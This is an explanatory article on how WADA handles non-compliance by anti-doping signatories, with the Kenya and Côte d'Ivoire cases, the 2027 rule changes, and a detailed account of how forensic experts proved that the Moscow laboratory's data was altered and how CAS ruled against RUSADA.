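A non-conformity becomes an allegation of non-compliance when WADA sends the signatory a formal notice. The notice lists the requirements at issue and their grades, any aggravating factors, the proposed consequences, and the reinstatement conditions, which the signatory would have to meet to become compliant again. WADA publishes the notice or a summary of it. The signatory has 21 days from receiving the notice to respond.

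If the signatory does nothing, it is treated as having admitted WADA's allegation. The allegation becomes a final decision without any court or panel looking at the evidence, and the proposed consequences and reinstatement conditions take effect at once. To avoid this, the signatory must send WADA a written statement disputing the allegation, the consequences or the conditions, along with 5,000 Swiss francs towards the cost of bringing the case. WADA can waive the payment for a signatory that has a genuine argument and can't afford it, but requesting a waiver doesn't extend the deadline for the statement.

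If the signatory disputes the allegation, WADA must take the case to CAS and prove the breach on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not). The disputed consequences do not bind the signatory until CAS orders them, unless CAS grants temporary measures. After an audit in September 2022, WADA alleged non-compliance over Russian sports legislation. RUSADA disputed the allegation in 2023, and WADA then referred the case to CAS, as eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration* reported.

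The default rule is severe, but without it a signatory could block a decision by ignoring WADA's letters, and WADA would have to litigate every case, even uncontested ones. By this point an ordinary signatory has also had months of correspondence about the same faults. Under this rule, however, a finding of non-compliance can become final without an independent panel examining the facts, because the signatory didn't object.

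That silence can harm others, so parties that would have had a right to join the CAS case without permission can appeal to CAS within 21 days of WADA publishing the decision. They can contest only the consequences that affect them, not the finding of non-compliance.

Under the 2027 text, the signatory can also use the 21 days to send WADA a plan to correct the faults within four months, or nine if the problem lies in its rules or in national law. This suspends the deadline while WADA considers the plan and, if the Executive Committee accepts it, while the signatory carries it out. A signatory that has already had a watchlist period for the same faults cannot use this route. It can still avoid the consequences by correcting every fault before they take effect, because WADA treats consequences as a last resort. If the signatory corrects the faults once the case is at CAS, WADA may agree to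 end the proceedings, but the signatory must then pay the costs of the arbitration, contribute to WADA's legal fees and accept consequences that make up for any harm its breach has caused.

Anti-doping rules treat agencies more leniently than athletes. An athlete who tests positive for a steroid normally has to stop competing before any hearing, while an agency with a Critical fault keeps its full standing for months, and often for more than a year. There are reasons for this, since suspending an agency can leave a whole country without testing and hurt athletes who have done nothing wrong.

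### The consequences

The compliance standard sets starting consequences for each grade of requirement, and these increase if the signatory has not met its reinstatement conditions after 12 months, and again after 24. If a signatory has broken requirements of different grades, the most serious grade determines the consequences. The main measures for a national anti-doping organisation in the 2027 version are:

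| Grade of breach | At once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Loss of WADA privileges; help and monitoring at the agency's expense | Closer outside supervision; no seats for its officials on other signatories' boards | Outside supervision of all its work; board ban of at least one year |
| High Priority | Loss of privileges; a capped fine; outside supervision or takeover; board ban; no new international events for the country | Another fine; no attendance by its officials at championships or the Games | Exclusion of the country's athletes from championships or the Games, unless they can compete as neutrals |
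| Critical | Loss of privileges; an uncapped fine; supervision or takeover; board ban; no attendance by officials at championships or the Games; limits on holding or awarding events in the country | Ban on the flag and anthem; exclusion of athletes, unless they can compete as neutrals; another fine; a request to public authorities to withhold funding | Suspension of recognition by the Olympic movement or other signatories |

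WADA privileges include WADA funding and seats on WADA committees. A federation faces different measures because it does not compete under a flag. After a Critical breach, its sport can be excluded immediately from continental and other multi-sport events, and after 12 months from the Olympic Games.

Aggravating factors "significantly" increase the consequences of a Critical breach, though the compliance standard gives no formula for the increase. These factors include covering up a breach, deliberately trying to corrupt the anti-doping system, persistently refusing to make a reasonable effort to correct a breach, and repeat offending. The duty to comply is absolute, so a signatory cannot reduce the consequences by proving that it meant no harm, though it can plead other extenuating circumstances. This rule resembles strict liability for athletes, except that an athlete who lacked intent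 can get a shorter ban.

WADA and CAS can depart from the starting points when the facts justify it. The consequences must be strong enough to make the signatory comply, punish it and deter others, but must not go further than the Code's aims require. The overriding aim is to keep the confidence of athletes and the public in the fight against doping. Nobody can measure that confidence precisely, so two reasonable panels could disagree about how severe the consequences should be. Before excluding athletes, WADA or CAS must consider whether they could compete as neutrals if they show that their agency's failure did not affect them, for example because other bodies had tested them properly for long enough.

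WADA can withdraw its own privileges, but other organisations have to apply most of the other consequences. Event organisers keep officials out of stadiums and flags off the podium, federations hold their championships elsewhere, and the IOC and the International Paralympic Committee apply the measures at their Games. An outside body that WADA approves, often another anti-doping agency, supervises or takes over the testing, and the non-compliant agency pays for it. When WADA confirmed the non-compliance of Sri Lanka's agency, it promised the other signatories a note on how to apply the consequences, according to Sri Lanka Sports' *WADA confirms non-compliance of the National Anti-Doping Organization of Sri Lanka*.

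A signatory that refuses to help commits a Critical breach itself. So does one that fails to move a championship out of a sanctioned country when required to, unless it can show that the move is practically impossible. WADA can only recommend that governments cut off funding, but it can get their officials barred from events. Those barred include the country's ministers, judges, members of parliament, police officers of the rank of captain or above, and the agency's staff. A head of state can still attend if the host country's leader invites them.

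### Kenya

WADA audited the Anti-Doping Agency of Kenya in May 2024. The auditors found serious gaps in legislation, governance, testing capacity and the agency's operational independence, according to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper. Sixteen months later the agency had still not dealt with several Critical requirements. Nation, another Kenyan newspaper, reported that 35 were outstanding.

On 11 September 2025 the Executive Committee followed the review committee's recommendation and alleged non-compliance. WADA (2025) announced that the consequences would take effect on 2 October unless Kenya disputed the notice. Kenya did not go to CAS. It made what WADA called significant progress and drew up a plan to correct the remaining faults within four months. WADA (2025) reported on 3 October that it had sent the case back to the review committee and would not apply the consequences for the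 time being.

The Executive Committee put Kenya on the watchlist in a vote that ended on 30 October. WADA (2025) warned that a new notice would follow automatically if Kenya had not satisfied the review committee by 2 March 2026. A WADA delegation visited Nairobi in late January and praised the agency's progress. *Kenya finally removed from WADA watchlist* (Joseph, 2026) reported on 28 February, two days before the deadline, that the agency's chair, Aphaxard Kiugu, had since announced that WADA had closed the procedure. The sports minister, Salim Mvurya, made the government's announcement the following week (Wangui, 2026, *Kenya removed from WADA compliance watchlist after reforms, says CS Mvurya*).

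*Kenya Removed from WADA Non-Compliance Watchlist*, from Kenya's Ministry of Youth Affairs, Creative Economy and Sports, credits the agency with stronger oversight and independence, better handling of cases and investigations, and a simpler system for tracking athletes' whereabouts. It also calls the government's response swift. That is generous, because almost 22 months passed between the audit and the announcement, while the correction periods for a Critical fault total only ten months.

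The dates suggest that the threat of consequences did more to make Kenya act than the earlier deadlines. Kenya produced a plan that satisfied the review committee within weeks of the notice, after more than a year of failing to finish the work. Some of that work was no doubt under way before September, so not all of the progress can be due to the notice. Closing the case means only that WADA was satisfied with the corrections, and WADA did not have to establish whether Kenya now catches more of its dopers.

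### Côte d'Ivoire

Côte d'Ivoire went through the same steps in a different order. WADA had found faults at the national agency through its questionnaire, without a full audit, and the agency had not corrected them. On 11 September 2025, the day of the Kenyan notice, WADA's Executive Committee put the agency on the watchlist for four months based on a correction plan.

The period ended on 11 January 2026 with the faults uncorrected, and WADA sent the formal notice the next day. According to WADA's statement, carried in Athletics Africa's *WADA sends notice of non-compliance to Côte d’Ivoire* (2026), the Ivorian agency had until midnight on 2 February to dispute the allegation, and the consequences would begin on 3 February. WADA published the dates early so that other signatories could prepare to apply the consequences.

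The agency had not finished correcting the faults in four months on the watchlist, but it did so before the notice's 21 days were over. The review committee checked the agency's evidence and recommended withdrawing the notice, the Executive Committee agreed, and WADA closed the case, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA withdraws notice of non-compliance sent to Côte d’Ivoire NADO* (2026).

Both countries kept their compliant status throughout and suffered no formal consequences. If WADA's aim is to get working agencies, these cases are successes. But other signatories can also learn from them that using up every deadline has very little consequence. WADA can counter this somewhat by putting a repeated fault on the fast track and, when the breach is Critical, treating repeat offending as an aggravating factor, though neither measure does much about an agency that is late for the first time.

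### Who is on the list

Very few cases reach a final finding. At the end of October 2025, WADA counted three non-compliant signatories: the national anti-doping organisations of Russia and Sri Lanka, and the International Fitness and Bodybuilding Federation.

As of December 2026, only Russia's place on the list is well established. WADA confirmed on 6 November 2026 that RUSADA was still non-compliant, according to *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (Teige, 2026). The other two names come from the 2025 count, and the list may have changed since. In late October 2025, the review committee assessed three cases of non-compliance and was due to make recommendations on them that December (WADA, 2025). The committee also discussed signatories whose cases had gone to CAS.

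Signatories stay on the list for very different lengths of time. The international federation for Basque pelota, a family of court games related to handball, joined it in October 2024 after failing to correct faults in its testing, and left in September 2025. Cameroon's agency, whose case also began with a questionnaire, left while the pelota federation was still on it, according to Sri Lanka Sports' *WADA removes Cameroon from its blacklist*. WADA declared the bodybuilding federation non-compliant in October 2022, and it was still on the list three years later, although the International Testing Agency praised its efforts to improve (ITA, 2025).

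At least five bodies, a tiny share of the signatories, spent some time on the list between October 2024 and October 2025. The list is best read as a record of the organisations that would not or could not correct their faults in time. Absence from it does not mean that a signatory runs a good programme, because WADA concentrates on the signatories it considers risky and lets those it catches correct their faults first. Kenya had dozens of Critical faults but never appeared among the non-compliant signatories in WADA's counts.

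### What changes in 2027

The 2027 text keeps this structure but changes some details. WADA's comparison with the 2024 text shows a new article on transparency, which allows WADA to publish the details of a corrective action report and then report on the signatory's progress, long before any formal notice. Athletes and journalists could therefore learn of an agency's faults while it still has time to correct them, but publication is optional.

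The 2027 text will give a signatory in Kenya's position less time to respond if its plan fails. Had Kenya missed its March 2026 deadline, WADA would have sent a new notice, and Côte d'Ivoire's case suggests that Kenya would then have had another 21 days. Under the 2027 text, the original notice is only suspended while the signatory carries out its plan, and the signatory has seven days to respond if the plan fails.

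WADA has also tried to limit the role of national agencies when their own country hosts a major event. Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) reported that in July 2026 WADA proposed amending the testing standard and the annex to the compliance standard that grades requirements. At the Olympic and Paralympic Games and senior world championships in Olympic sports, the host country's agency would not help plan tests or choose which athletes to test, and its staff would not collect samples from their own country's athletes. On 26 November, WADA's Foundation Board approved restrictions on how host agencies take part in planning tests and selecting athletes at the Games, according to A Mile A Minute.

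Cases already under way on 1 January 2027 will follow the new procedure, including its watchlist rules. Changes to the substance of a signatory's duties or to the consequences of non-compliance will apply to those cases only if they benefit the signatory.

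## How the altering of the Moscow laboratory's data was proved

Most compliance cases concern work that a signatory has not finished, but the case that WADA took to CAS in January 2020 was about altered test records. WADA's experts had spent most of 2019 proving that someone had altered them.

### How the laboratory hid positive tests

After the 2014 German documentary, WADA set up a commission under the lawyer Richard Pound. Its work led to the 2015 finding against RUSADA and the suspension of the Moscow laboratory, the only WADA-accredited laboratory in Russia. In May 2016 the American press published allegations by the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, that the state had sponsored the doping. WADA appointed McLaren, who had sat on Pound's commission, to investigate.

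McLaren's *Report to the President of WADA by the Independent Person* (July 2016) covered two ways of protecting athletes who doped. The Court of Arbitration for Sport summarised both in its award.

One method of hiding positive results began after the laboratory's first screening of a sample. If the screening pointed to a banned substance, a go-between used the bottle number to get the athlete's name from RUSADA. A deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory to "save" or "quarantine" the sample. On a "save" order, the laboratory stopped the analysis and reported a negative result to WADA. Its staff then falsified the laboratory's database to match.

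The other method was to swap the urine, because another laboratory could still have retested it and detected the doping. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the conspirators passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall of the laboratory's secure area, opened them in the room next door and replaced the contents with clean urine. McLaren found that the sports ministry had directed and overseen all this with help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

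*The Independent Person 2nd Report*, which McLaren delivered in December 2016, described an institutional conspiracy across summer and winter sports. He had asked for the laboratory's server data and stored samples but received neither.

### Why WADA needed the original data

The laboratory's staff recorded results in a laboratory information management system (LIMS), a database with an entry for each sample. The entries were based on raw files from the testing instruments and PDF charts that analysts made from those files. Someone could change a LIMS entry in seconds, but the raw files and charts might still contradict it.

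In October 2017 WADA obtained a copy of the database from a whistleblower, covering January 2012 to August 2015. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, the copy was exported on 3 September 2015. The Initiative understood that Rodchenkov and his former deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, had supplied it. The copy contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported, as McLaren had described. The International Paralympic Committee's *WADA meets with International Federations* reported that WADA's investigators rebuilt the database, concluded that it was authentic and shared their findings with the sports federations.

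A suspicious screening result does not prove doping, so WADA needed the laboratory's own data to establish which results were true positives and to clear the other athletes. It made access to the data and the stored samples a condition of RUSADA's return to compliance. In November 2017, Russian officials refused to release the samples, and their letters did not address the electronic data. By May 2018, WADA's Compliance Review Committee saw no progress.

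WADA then relaxed its terms. In June 2018 it told the sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, that it would treat the condition as met if the Investigative Committee, the state body that had sealed the samples, unconditionally agreed to provide the data and samples later that year. Kolobkov replied on 13 September that Russia would give access after RUSADA's reinstatement and with the Investigative Committee's consent. Although this reply set conditions, WADA's Executive Committee reinstated RUSADA a week later, a decision The Moscow Times (2019) called controversial.

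The reinstatement came with two new conditions. RUSADA and the sports ministry had to "procure" that WADA received the authentic data by 31 December 2018 and that any sample re-analysis WADA required was complete by 30 June 2019. WADA classed both as Critical requirements.

WADA had given up its strongest means of pressure before receiving anything, but it had also, intentionally or not, put itself in a much better legal position. In its legal note on the award, WADA (2021) explained that it could not bring a case over the older doping scheme under the 2018 compliance standard because the standard was not retroactive. But failing to deliver authentic data by the end of 2018 would be a new breach under the new rules.

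### Copying the data

A WADA team arrived in Moscow on 17 December 2018 to copy the data, but left without it because the two sides could not agree on the terms of access. The deadline had passed by the time a second team entered the laboratory on 10 January 2019. By 17 January, that team had copied more than 23 terabytes from sources including the two disks of the LIMS server, a second server called Server One, and 19 computers attached to the testing instruments. In April, the Russian authorities sent 2,262 stored samples.

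WADA's investigators examined the data with Eoghan Casey and Thomas Souvignet, forensic experts at the University of Lausanne. They rebuilt the laboratory "in a virtual sense", as WADA put it in The Moscow Times, and matched the files to the instruments that had produced them. By September they had found enough anomalies for WADA to open a fast-track compliance procedure.

The evidence depends on how computers date and delete files. A computer stamps files and log entries with the time on its own clock, so a person who sets the clock back can make a new change look old. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it. The contents stay on the disk until the computer writes over them, and until then an expert may be able to recover them by a technique called carving. Filling the disk's free space with zeros destroys these remnants.

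The laboratory's system administrator, Evgeny Mochalov, did all of these things in the weeks around WADA's visits. RUSADA did not dispute the activities that WADA's experts attributed to him on the servers, only their purpose. The CAS panel found that they included the following:

| Date | Activity on the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Set the LIMS clock to 12 November 2015, and created and deleted files; deleted at least 450 database backups from 2016; overwrote free space on the main disk with zeros; set the clock to 11 August 2015 and formatted the second disk; deleted the logs of these commands |
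| 1–9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders from the LIMS server, the instrument computers and their recycle bins |
| 8 January | Set the clock to 23 May 2015; replaced the database with an earlier version; deleted 632 database files; ran scripts that altered and backdated others, then deleted the scripts |
| 9 January | Deleted the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | Deleted 101 sequence files and 137 PDFs from the main LIMS disk |
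| 16 January | Set Server One's clock to 19 August 2015; formatted its second disk; overwrote free space on its main disk; deleted the logs of the overwriting |

The panel introduced its list by placing these events in December 2017 and January 2018, but the dated entries and the rest of the award show that this is a mistake. WADA's review committee counted 623 database files deleted on 8 January, while the panel counted 632.

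Anyone who trusted the false timestamps would have thought the changes were made during or just after Rodchenkov's time at the laboratory, three years before they really happened. He was still director in May and August 2015, and by 12 November he had only just resigned. When Mochalov tried to return the clock to 8 January 2019, he swapped the day and month and set it to 1 August.

The Russian side had warned that Server One might not restart if WADA's team removed the disks, and had offered to transfer the contents to a new server. WADA agreed. On 16 January, the day the Russians completed the transfer, Mochalov formatted one disk and overwrote the free space on another while WADA's team was in the laboratory. WADA's review committee could not determine what he had erased, and said the Russian authorities did not mention any of the December or January activity until October 2019, when WADA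 confronted them with the evidence.

### Three changed test results

Comparing the database WADA received in 2019 with the whistleblower's copy was the obvious way to look for changes, but a difference alone could not show which database someone had altered.

From the Moscow disks, WADA's experts recovered deleted backups of the database from 6 and 9 January 2019. According to WADA, the first was consistent with the whistleblower's copy and still contained the incriminating results, while the second was consistent with the database that WADA's team copied and no longer contained them. WADA therefore had versions from the laboratory's own server from before and after the results were removed. Both backups dated from after the overwriting of 17 December, and the panel recorded no later overwriting of the LIMS disk, which may explain why they were recoverable.

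The experts used the two backups to identify changes to the results of three Russian athletes. Two cases concerned the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone, epitestosterone. Taking testosterone raises this ratio. A female track and field athlete's 2013 sample had a ratio above 4 to 1, enough to require further investigation, but someone had changed the recorded ratio to 2.3 to 1. A female curler's 2013 sample had a confirmed ratio above 7 to 1, but someone had deleted the confirmation. In the third case, the laboratory had confirmed furosemide, a drug that increases urine production, in a female skater's 2012 sample, and that finding had also disappeared. The PDF charts for the curler and the skater showed signs of manipulation too.

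Three results are a small part of a database covering thousands of athletes' samples. But the changes are hard to explain as accidents, since all three removed evidence of possible doping.

### The forged messages

The LIMS database also stored messages between laboratory staff, and WADA called the changes to these its "smoking gun".

In August 2019 Kolobkov wrote to WADA's president that the Russian authorities had found messages in which Rodchenkov and Sobolevsky discussed money and dirty samples. He said the two men had extorted money from athletes and coaches by threatening to manipulate test results. If this were true, Rodchenkov, who exposed the doping scheme, would have been running it for his own profit and not for the state.

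WADA's experts compared the messages in the two databases. Three had different contents, ten appeared only in the 2019 version, and 25 appeared only in the whistleblower's copy. On 7 June 2013, for example, Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of sample reception, had sent Sobolevsky a message that read "OK". In the 2019 version, the message came from Rodchenkov, who told Sobolevsky to treat the files according to "the scheme" and take his bonus home. Associated Press' *Doping report obtained by AP shows depths of Russia cover-up* (2019) called this rewriting one of the most brazen parts of the operation.

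Deleting the messages helped the Russian side in another way. Kudryavtsev had been an important witness against Rodchenkov in earlier CAS cases. In one of the deleted messages, he told a colleague to have a particular time of receipt written on a sample's custody record.

WADA's experts could prove that someone had rewritten the three messages without using the whistleblower's copy at all. They had four kinds of evidence:

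- LIMS kept a log of its users' actions. Someone had deleted the log entries for messages from the database WADA received, but the experts recovered older entries from deleted space on the disk. These contained the original short texts.
- LIMS numbered messages in order. Two of the rewritten messages had new times as well as new texts. Message 309, for instance, had moved from 10:55 to 11:05, which put its number out of sequence.
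- The new texts were longer than the old ones. Where a new text did not fit into the space that the old one had occupied, the database had split it between two places. The experts found no other messages stored like this.
- The order in which the computer had written to the message file placed the changes between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

RUSADA replied that the messages in the recovered and delivered databases were identical. But under cross-examination, its witness Dmitry Kovalev accepted that this was true only of the existing records in the recovered files, not of the deleted records WADA's experts had relied on.

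The panel took care to start with the recovered fragments alone, and found from them that someone had rewritten the three messages. It then used the whistleblower's copy to decide whether the other 35 differences were also forgeries. By that point it had good reason to trust the copy, because WADA had held it since October 2017, more than a year before the changes, and some of its contents matched fragments from the laboratory's own disk.

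WADA's counsel asked Paul Wang, RUSADA's independent forensic expert, how messages from the copy could have ended up in the deleted space of the later database if they had never existed in Moscow. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there. The presiding arbitrator told Wang he could rule this out because nobody in the case had alleged it, and Wang said he had no other explanation. The last recorded remote login to the laboratory's systems was on 9 June 2016, and the Investigative Committee secured the building later that month. The panel called the experts' inability to offer a satisfactory explanation "compelling evidence" that all 38 differences were intentional.

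### RUSADA's explanation

RUSADA mainly argued that Mochalov had been maintaining a live computer system. Mochalov said this in a witness statement, and forensic experts working with the Russian authorities had offered similar explanations during WADA's investigation. WADA's experts and its review committee found problems with each explanation.

| Russian explanation | Problem with it |
|---|---|
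| Mochalov deleted the 450 backups to free disk space, after copying them to his work computer | The disk was already about 93% empty, and a forensic copy of his computer contained no trace of the backups |
| He wrote zeros to the disk to test its speed | This did not explain why he chose a command that made deleted data unrecoverable |
| He set the clock back because LIMS was unstable, as his predecessor had advised | A report by the security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself filed, found no indications of instability in the server databases in those months |
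| He deleted unnecessary files, as part of routine maintenance, in January | The experts found no similar deletions in earlier Januaries, and 79% of the files dated from 2008 to 2017 |
| He accidentally overwrote the database on 22 December and restored it from a backup on 8 January | He waited 17 days and did not tell WADA, and the Russian authorities never produced the backup |

WADA and the Russian authorities had corresponded at length about preserving the data, so the panel reasoned that an administrator who needed to make such large changes just before WADA copied the data would have recorded them and told WADA at the first opportunity. The panel found this enough to reject Mochalov's account.

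On the eve of the hearing in November 2020, the panel learned that Mochalov had severe pneumonia and could not testify, though RUSADA provided no medical evidence. The panel kept his statement on the record but gave it very little weight. Kovalev and another Russian expert had based their explanations on what Mochalov told them, so their evidence added little. The panel also found Kovalev evasive and not credible. In April 2026 *Olympic deception*, an investigation by the Russian news outlet The Insider, identified Kovalev as an FSB colonel. The panel had based its view of him on his testimony and had not relied on any such connection.

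In October 2019 the Russian authorities gave WADA another hard drive to support their explanations. They said it held copies of Mochalov's computer and a test server. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered this material too, in the days before its delivery, and RUSADA did not rely on it at the hearing.

In 2019, Yuriy Ganus, then RUSADA's director general, accepted much of WADA's case. He said publicly that there was proof that the database had been changed in December 2018 and January 2019, and wrote in a letter that those responsible for Russian sport's recovery had "betrayed" his agency.

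### The dispute over the whistleblower's copy

RUSADA's objections to the whistleblower's copy were stronger than its account of the deletions. It received the copy only in February 2020, and WADA withheld some files to protect a confidential witness. The panel twice refused to order the release of those files. In comments on the award, RUSADA argued that nobody had properly verified the copy's origin, and that Kaspersky had found no trace of it on the laboratory's servers. It also pointed out that former laboratory employees had logged in remotely from the United States more than 350 times before June 2016. The Investigative Committee of Russia said that Rodchenkov and unidentified others had falsified the database.

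The panel found enough tampering to establish the breach without this copy. A finding based only on the copy would have been open to serious criticism, because a party should normally be able to examine all the evidence against it. The absence of traces on the servers is weak evidence when someone has deleted logs and overwritten free space there. Logins that ended in June 2016 cannot explain changes made after 25 November 2018.

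RUSADA also complained that WADA's investigators had spent about ten months and more than 6,000 hours on their analysis, while RUSADA had only a fraction of that time to respond. This may well have put RUSADA at a disadvantage, particularly with the whistleblower's copy. The short time matters less for the deletions, because Mochalov worked at the laboratory and could have explained them at any time.

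Another complaint was that WADA had given the laboratory's staff no instructions on preparing the system, so they had kept using it normally. Clearer instructions, or a copy made at the first visit in November, would have left less room for argument. But the Russian side knew what WADA wanted, because Kolobkov himself had written in September 2018 of copying the data under conditions that would preserve the evidence's integrity.

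Finally, RUSADA said that WADA had received all the raw instrument data, which nobody could manipulate, and had ignored it. WADA's review committee disagreed that the data was complete. It had looked at 298 athletes whom WADA had singled out for investigation. TASS, the Russian state news agency, published figures from the committee's report. According to these, the data for 116 athletes differed materially between the sources. For another 29, the sources agreed but raw data and PDFs were missing. In total, the problems affected 145 athletes, almost half. The surviving raw files may be genuine, but they cannot replace the missing ones.

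### Tampering as the breach

The only factual question the panel had to decide was whether WADA had received authentic data. It was convinced that WADA had not, even by a stricter standard of proof than the rules required. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of altering the data, and the panel did not find that RUSADA had. The changes were made while the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory, and whether RUSADA was liable for them was a separate legal question.

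This is why RUSADA could not win by arguing that the deletions had left the relevant test results unchanged. The panel rejected that argument because of the three athletes' results, but said it did not strictly need to address the argument.

Because the records had to be delivered intact, destroying them was itself the breach. If WADA had instead been required to prove the hidden doping, RUSADA would have been safer the more evidence was destroyed. The rule could not bring back the lost evidence, and the panel accepted that nobody would ever know how many cheating athletes or officials had escaped detection. The data that survived was still useful, however. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* reported that tribunals were still sanctioning athletes on the basis of the laboratory's data in 2026.

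WADA was also lucky that the two backups and the old message logs survived. If Mochalov had overwritten the LIMS disk again after 9 January, WADA's experts might have lost them. The experts would still have had the unexplained deletions and the whistleblower's copy, but RUSADA's objections to that copy would have been much harder to dismiss.

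## How the Court of Arbitration for Sport judged RUSADA

RUSADA denied the tampering, but it also argued that the compliance standard did not bind it, that it could not be held responsible for what other people did in a laboratory it did not control, and that WADA's proposed consequences were excessive. Forensic experts could not settle any of these three arguments. The panel's answers to them matter to every signatory, because any government can interfere with its country's anti-doping work.

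### The hearing

WADA's Executive Committee alleged on 9 December 2019 that RUSADA was non-compliant. RUSADA disputed the allegation on 27 December, and WADA took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) on 9 January 2020. CAS noted in its award that this was its first case under the compliance standard, so the panel had no earlier ruling on the standard to follow.

RUSADA challenged WADA's choice of arbitrator, Fumagalli, and WADA challenged RUSADA's choice, Gharavi. The council that oversees CAS rejected both challenges. RUSADA and the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees also objected to the way Williams became president of the panel. The other two arbitrators had picked him from a special list of only nine names, and CAS would not say how it had compiled the list. The objectors cited a 2003 ruling in which Switzerland's highest court had approved CAS's general list, which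 then had at least 150 names. The panel answered that the ruling set no minimum, that nine candidates gave the arbitrators a real choice, and that such cases were rare. RUSADA had said it was not questioning Williams's own independence.

Several sports bodies joined the case because they would be affected by the consequences or would have to apply them. The IOC and the International Paralympic Committee took no position on whether the measures were lawful, but they wanted them to be as tough as fairness allowed and possible to apply. WADA's definition of a Russian government representative covered civil servants with diplomatic status, army officers from captain upwards and the staff of the security services, with equivalents in every region. The two committees said that nobody could list everyone it covered. The IOC worried that the definition might even include one of its own members, Yelena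 Isinbayeva.

Russia made up about a quarter of the market for the International Ice Hockey Federation's world championships, and the federation expected to lose 10% to 20% of its revenue if the Russian team had to play as neutrals. Alexander Gusev, a ten-year-old skateboarder who hoped to qualify for the Tokyo Olympics, was among the Russian athletes who intervened. His lawyers pointed out that he could not have taken part in a doping scheme that ran from 2012 to 2015, and asked how a child could be expected to pay for proving that the Moscow database did not incriminate him.

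The panel admitted these parties because they had a stake in the consequences, so it withheld from them the forensic exhibits, which concerned only the breach. The hearing ran from 2 to 5 November 2020, with the arbitrators attending by video because of the pandemic. It was private because RUSADA and the two Russian committees had objected to a public hearing. By the end, the case file exceeded 48,000 pages.

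The panel decided the case afresh. It weighed the evidence itself and could choose its own consequences, rather than only reviewing whether WADA's Executive Committee had acted reasonably on the information it had. This helped WADA against one common complaint. The Russian Olympic Committee and others said that WADA had never heard them during its internal procedure, and the panel replied that the arbitration cured any such failure because they could now submit evidence and arguments. But deciding the case afresh also meant that the panel had no reason to defer to WADA on the consequences, and it rejected much of what WADA wanted.

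The panel rejected RUSADA's complaint that it had too little time to study the data. Russian forensic experts had been discussing the data with WADA for months before the case began, and RUSADA needed only to answer WADA's allegations, not repeat the whole investigation. It had also filed about 22,000 pages. RUSADA's independent expert, Wang, testified that RUSADA had told him not to analyse the data, which weakens the complaint considerably but doesn't address the files WADA withheld.

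### Whether a later standard could bind RUSADA

RUSADA agreed that it had signed the Code, that the 2015 version bound it, and that this version let WADA amend the Code and adopt new standards without asking each signatory. But it objected to the size of the change. Under the Code it accepted in 2008, WADA monitored compliance, while the IOC and the federations decided what to do about failures. The 2018 rules created a central procedure that could end in severe consequences. RUSADA's expert on Swiss contract law, Christoph Müller, argued that one party can change a contract alone only within limits that both parties agreed on, or could at least have foreseen, when they made it.

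RUSADA also denied that its silence meant consent. WADA had circulated the first drafts on 1 June 2017 and accepted comments on the next drafts until 14 October, a period that included the Russian summer holidays. RUSADA said it was busy at the time with its own reinstatement and an audit. It also could not show its disagreement by leaving the Code, because it would then have had to give up its work.

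The panel found that RUSADA had consented through its conduct. Experts on both sides agreed that silence alone is not consent under Swiss law, but that a party's behaviour, including its silence, can be. RUSADA had not commented on the drafts or asked for more time. It underwent an audit under the new standard in December 2018. That year it also had 220 copies of the standard printed for officials, sports federations and the media, and drew their attention to the consequences if Russia did not meet WADA's conditions. In January 2019 it wrote to WADA that it was working to meet the data condition. When it disputed the notice of non-compliance that December, it relied on the standard's provision for disputes. It had never expressly accepted the 2009 and 2015 versions of the Code either, yet it did not deny that they had bound it.

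The panel also considered the change foreseeable. The 2015 Code already stated that a signatory's non-compliance could cost its country international events, and it mentioned "symbolic consequences" as well. RUSADA had also invoked an article of the Swiss Civil Code that stops people from signing away too much of their freedom. The panel held that this article protects a party subject to another's arbitrary decisions, and that RUSADA was not in that position.

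There was also a practical reason. WADA makes the same contract with every signatory, and each one accepts the rules on the understanding that the others must follow them. If a signatory could say nothing for years and then reject the rules once a case began, nobody would know which rules applied to whom.

RUSADA handed out 220 copies of the standard with a warning about the penalties, which is strong evidence that it had accepted it. The panel also relied, less convincingly, on letters from the sports minister, Kolobkov, who had agreed to WADA's conditions. It found it inconceivable that he had acted without RUSADA's knowledge and cooperation. RUSADA said that it had taken no part in those talks and learned the result from a letter of 25 September 2018. The Code requires a national agency to be independent of its government, so a minister's promise is odd evidence of the agency's consent.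 The panel could probably have reached the same result without the letters.

RUSADA also argued that rules this severe belonged in the Code, not in a technical standard that a simple majority of WADA's 12-member Executive Committee can adopt. The panel did not address this argument separately in its reasons on the standard's validity. It may have seen no need to, since the Board had unanimously amended the Code in November 2017 to support the new standard.

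WADA later moved the main provisions into the 2021 Code and asked signatories to confirm in writing that they would follow the Code and the standards. In its comments on the award, RUSADA cited both steps as proof that it had been right. The steps are better evidence that WADA saw a weak point and wanted to avoid another dispute over it.

The Russian Olympic Committee went further and argued that WADA had no power to create a compliance system. It noted that WADA's statutes refer to winning a "moral and political commitment" to follow its recommendations, and do not mention sanctions. The panel replied that the statutes allow WADA to make contracts in pursuit of its aims, and that a power to make contracts implies a power to enforce them.

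### Liability for what state officials did

Nobody disputed that RUSADA had no control over the Moscow data, or that WADA knew this when it set the condition. The panel had to decide whether an organisation can be in breach because of what other people did.

WADA relied first on the word "procure". A party that undertakes to procure something promises that it will happen, even if someone else has to do it. The standard also says that interference by public authorities never excuses a signatory or counts as a mitigating factor. Swiss law recognises promises of this kind. Under the Code of Obligations, a person who guarantees that a third party will perform must pay damages if the third party does not.

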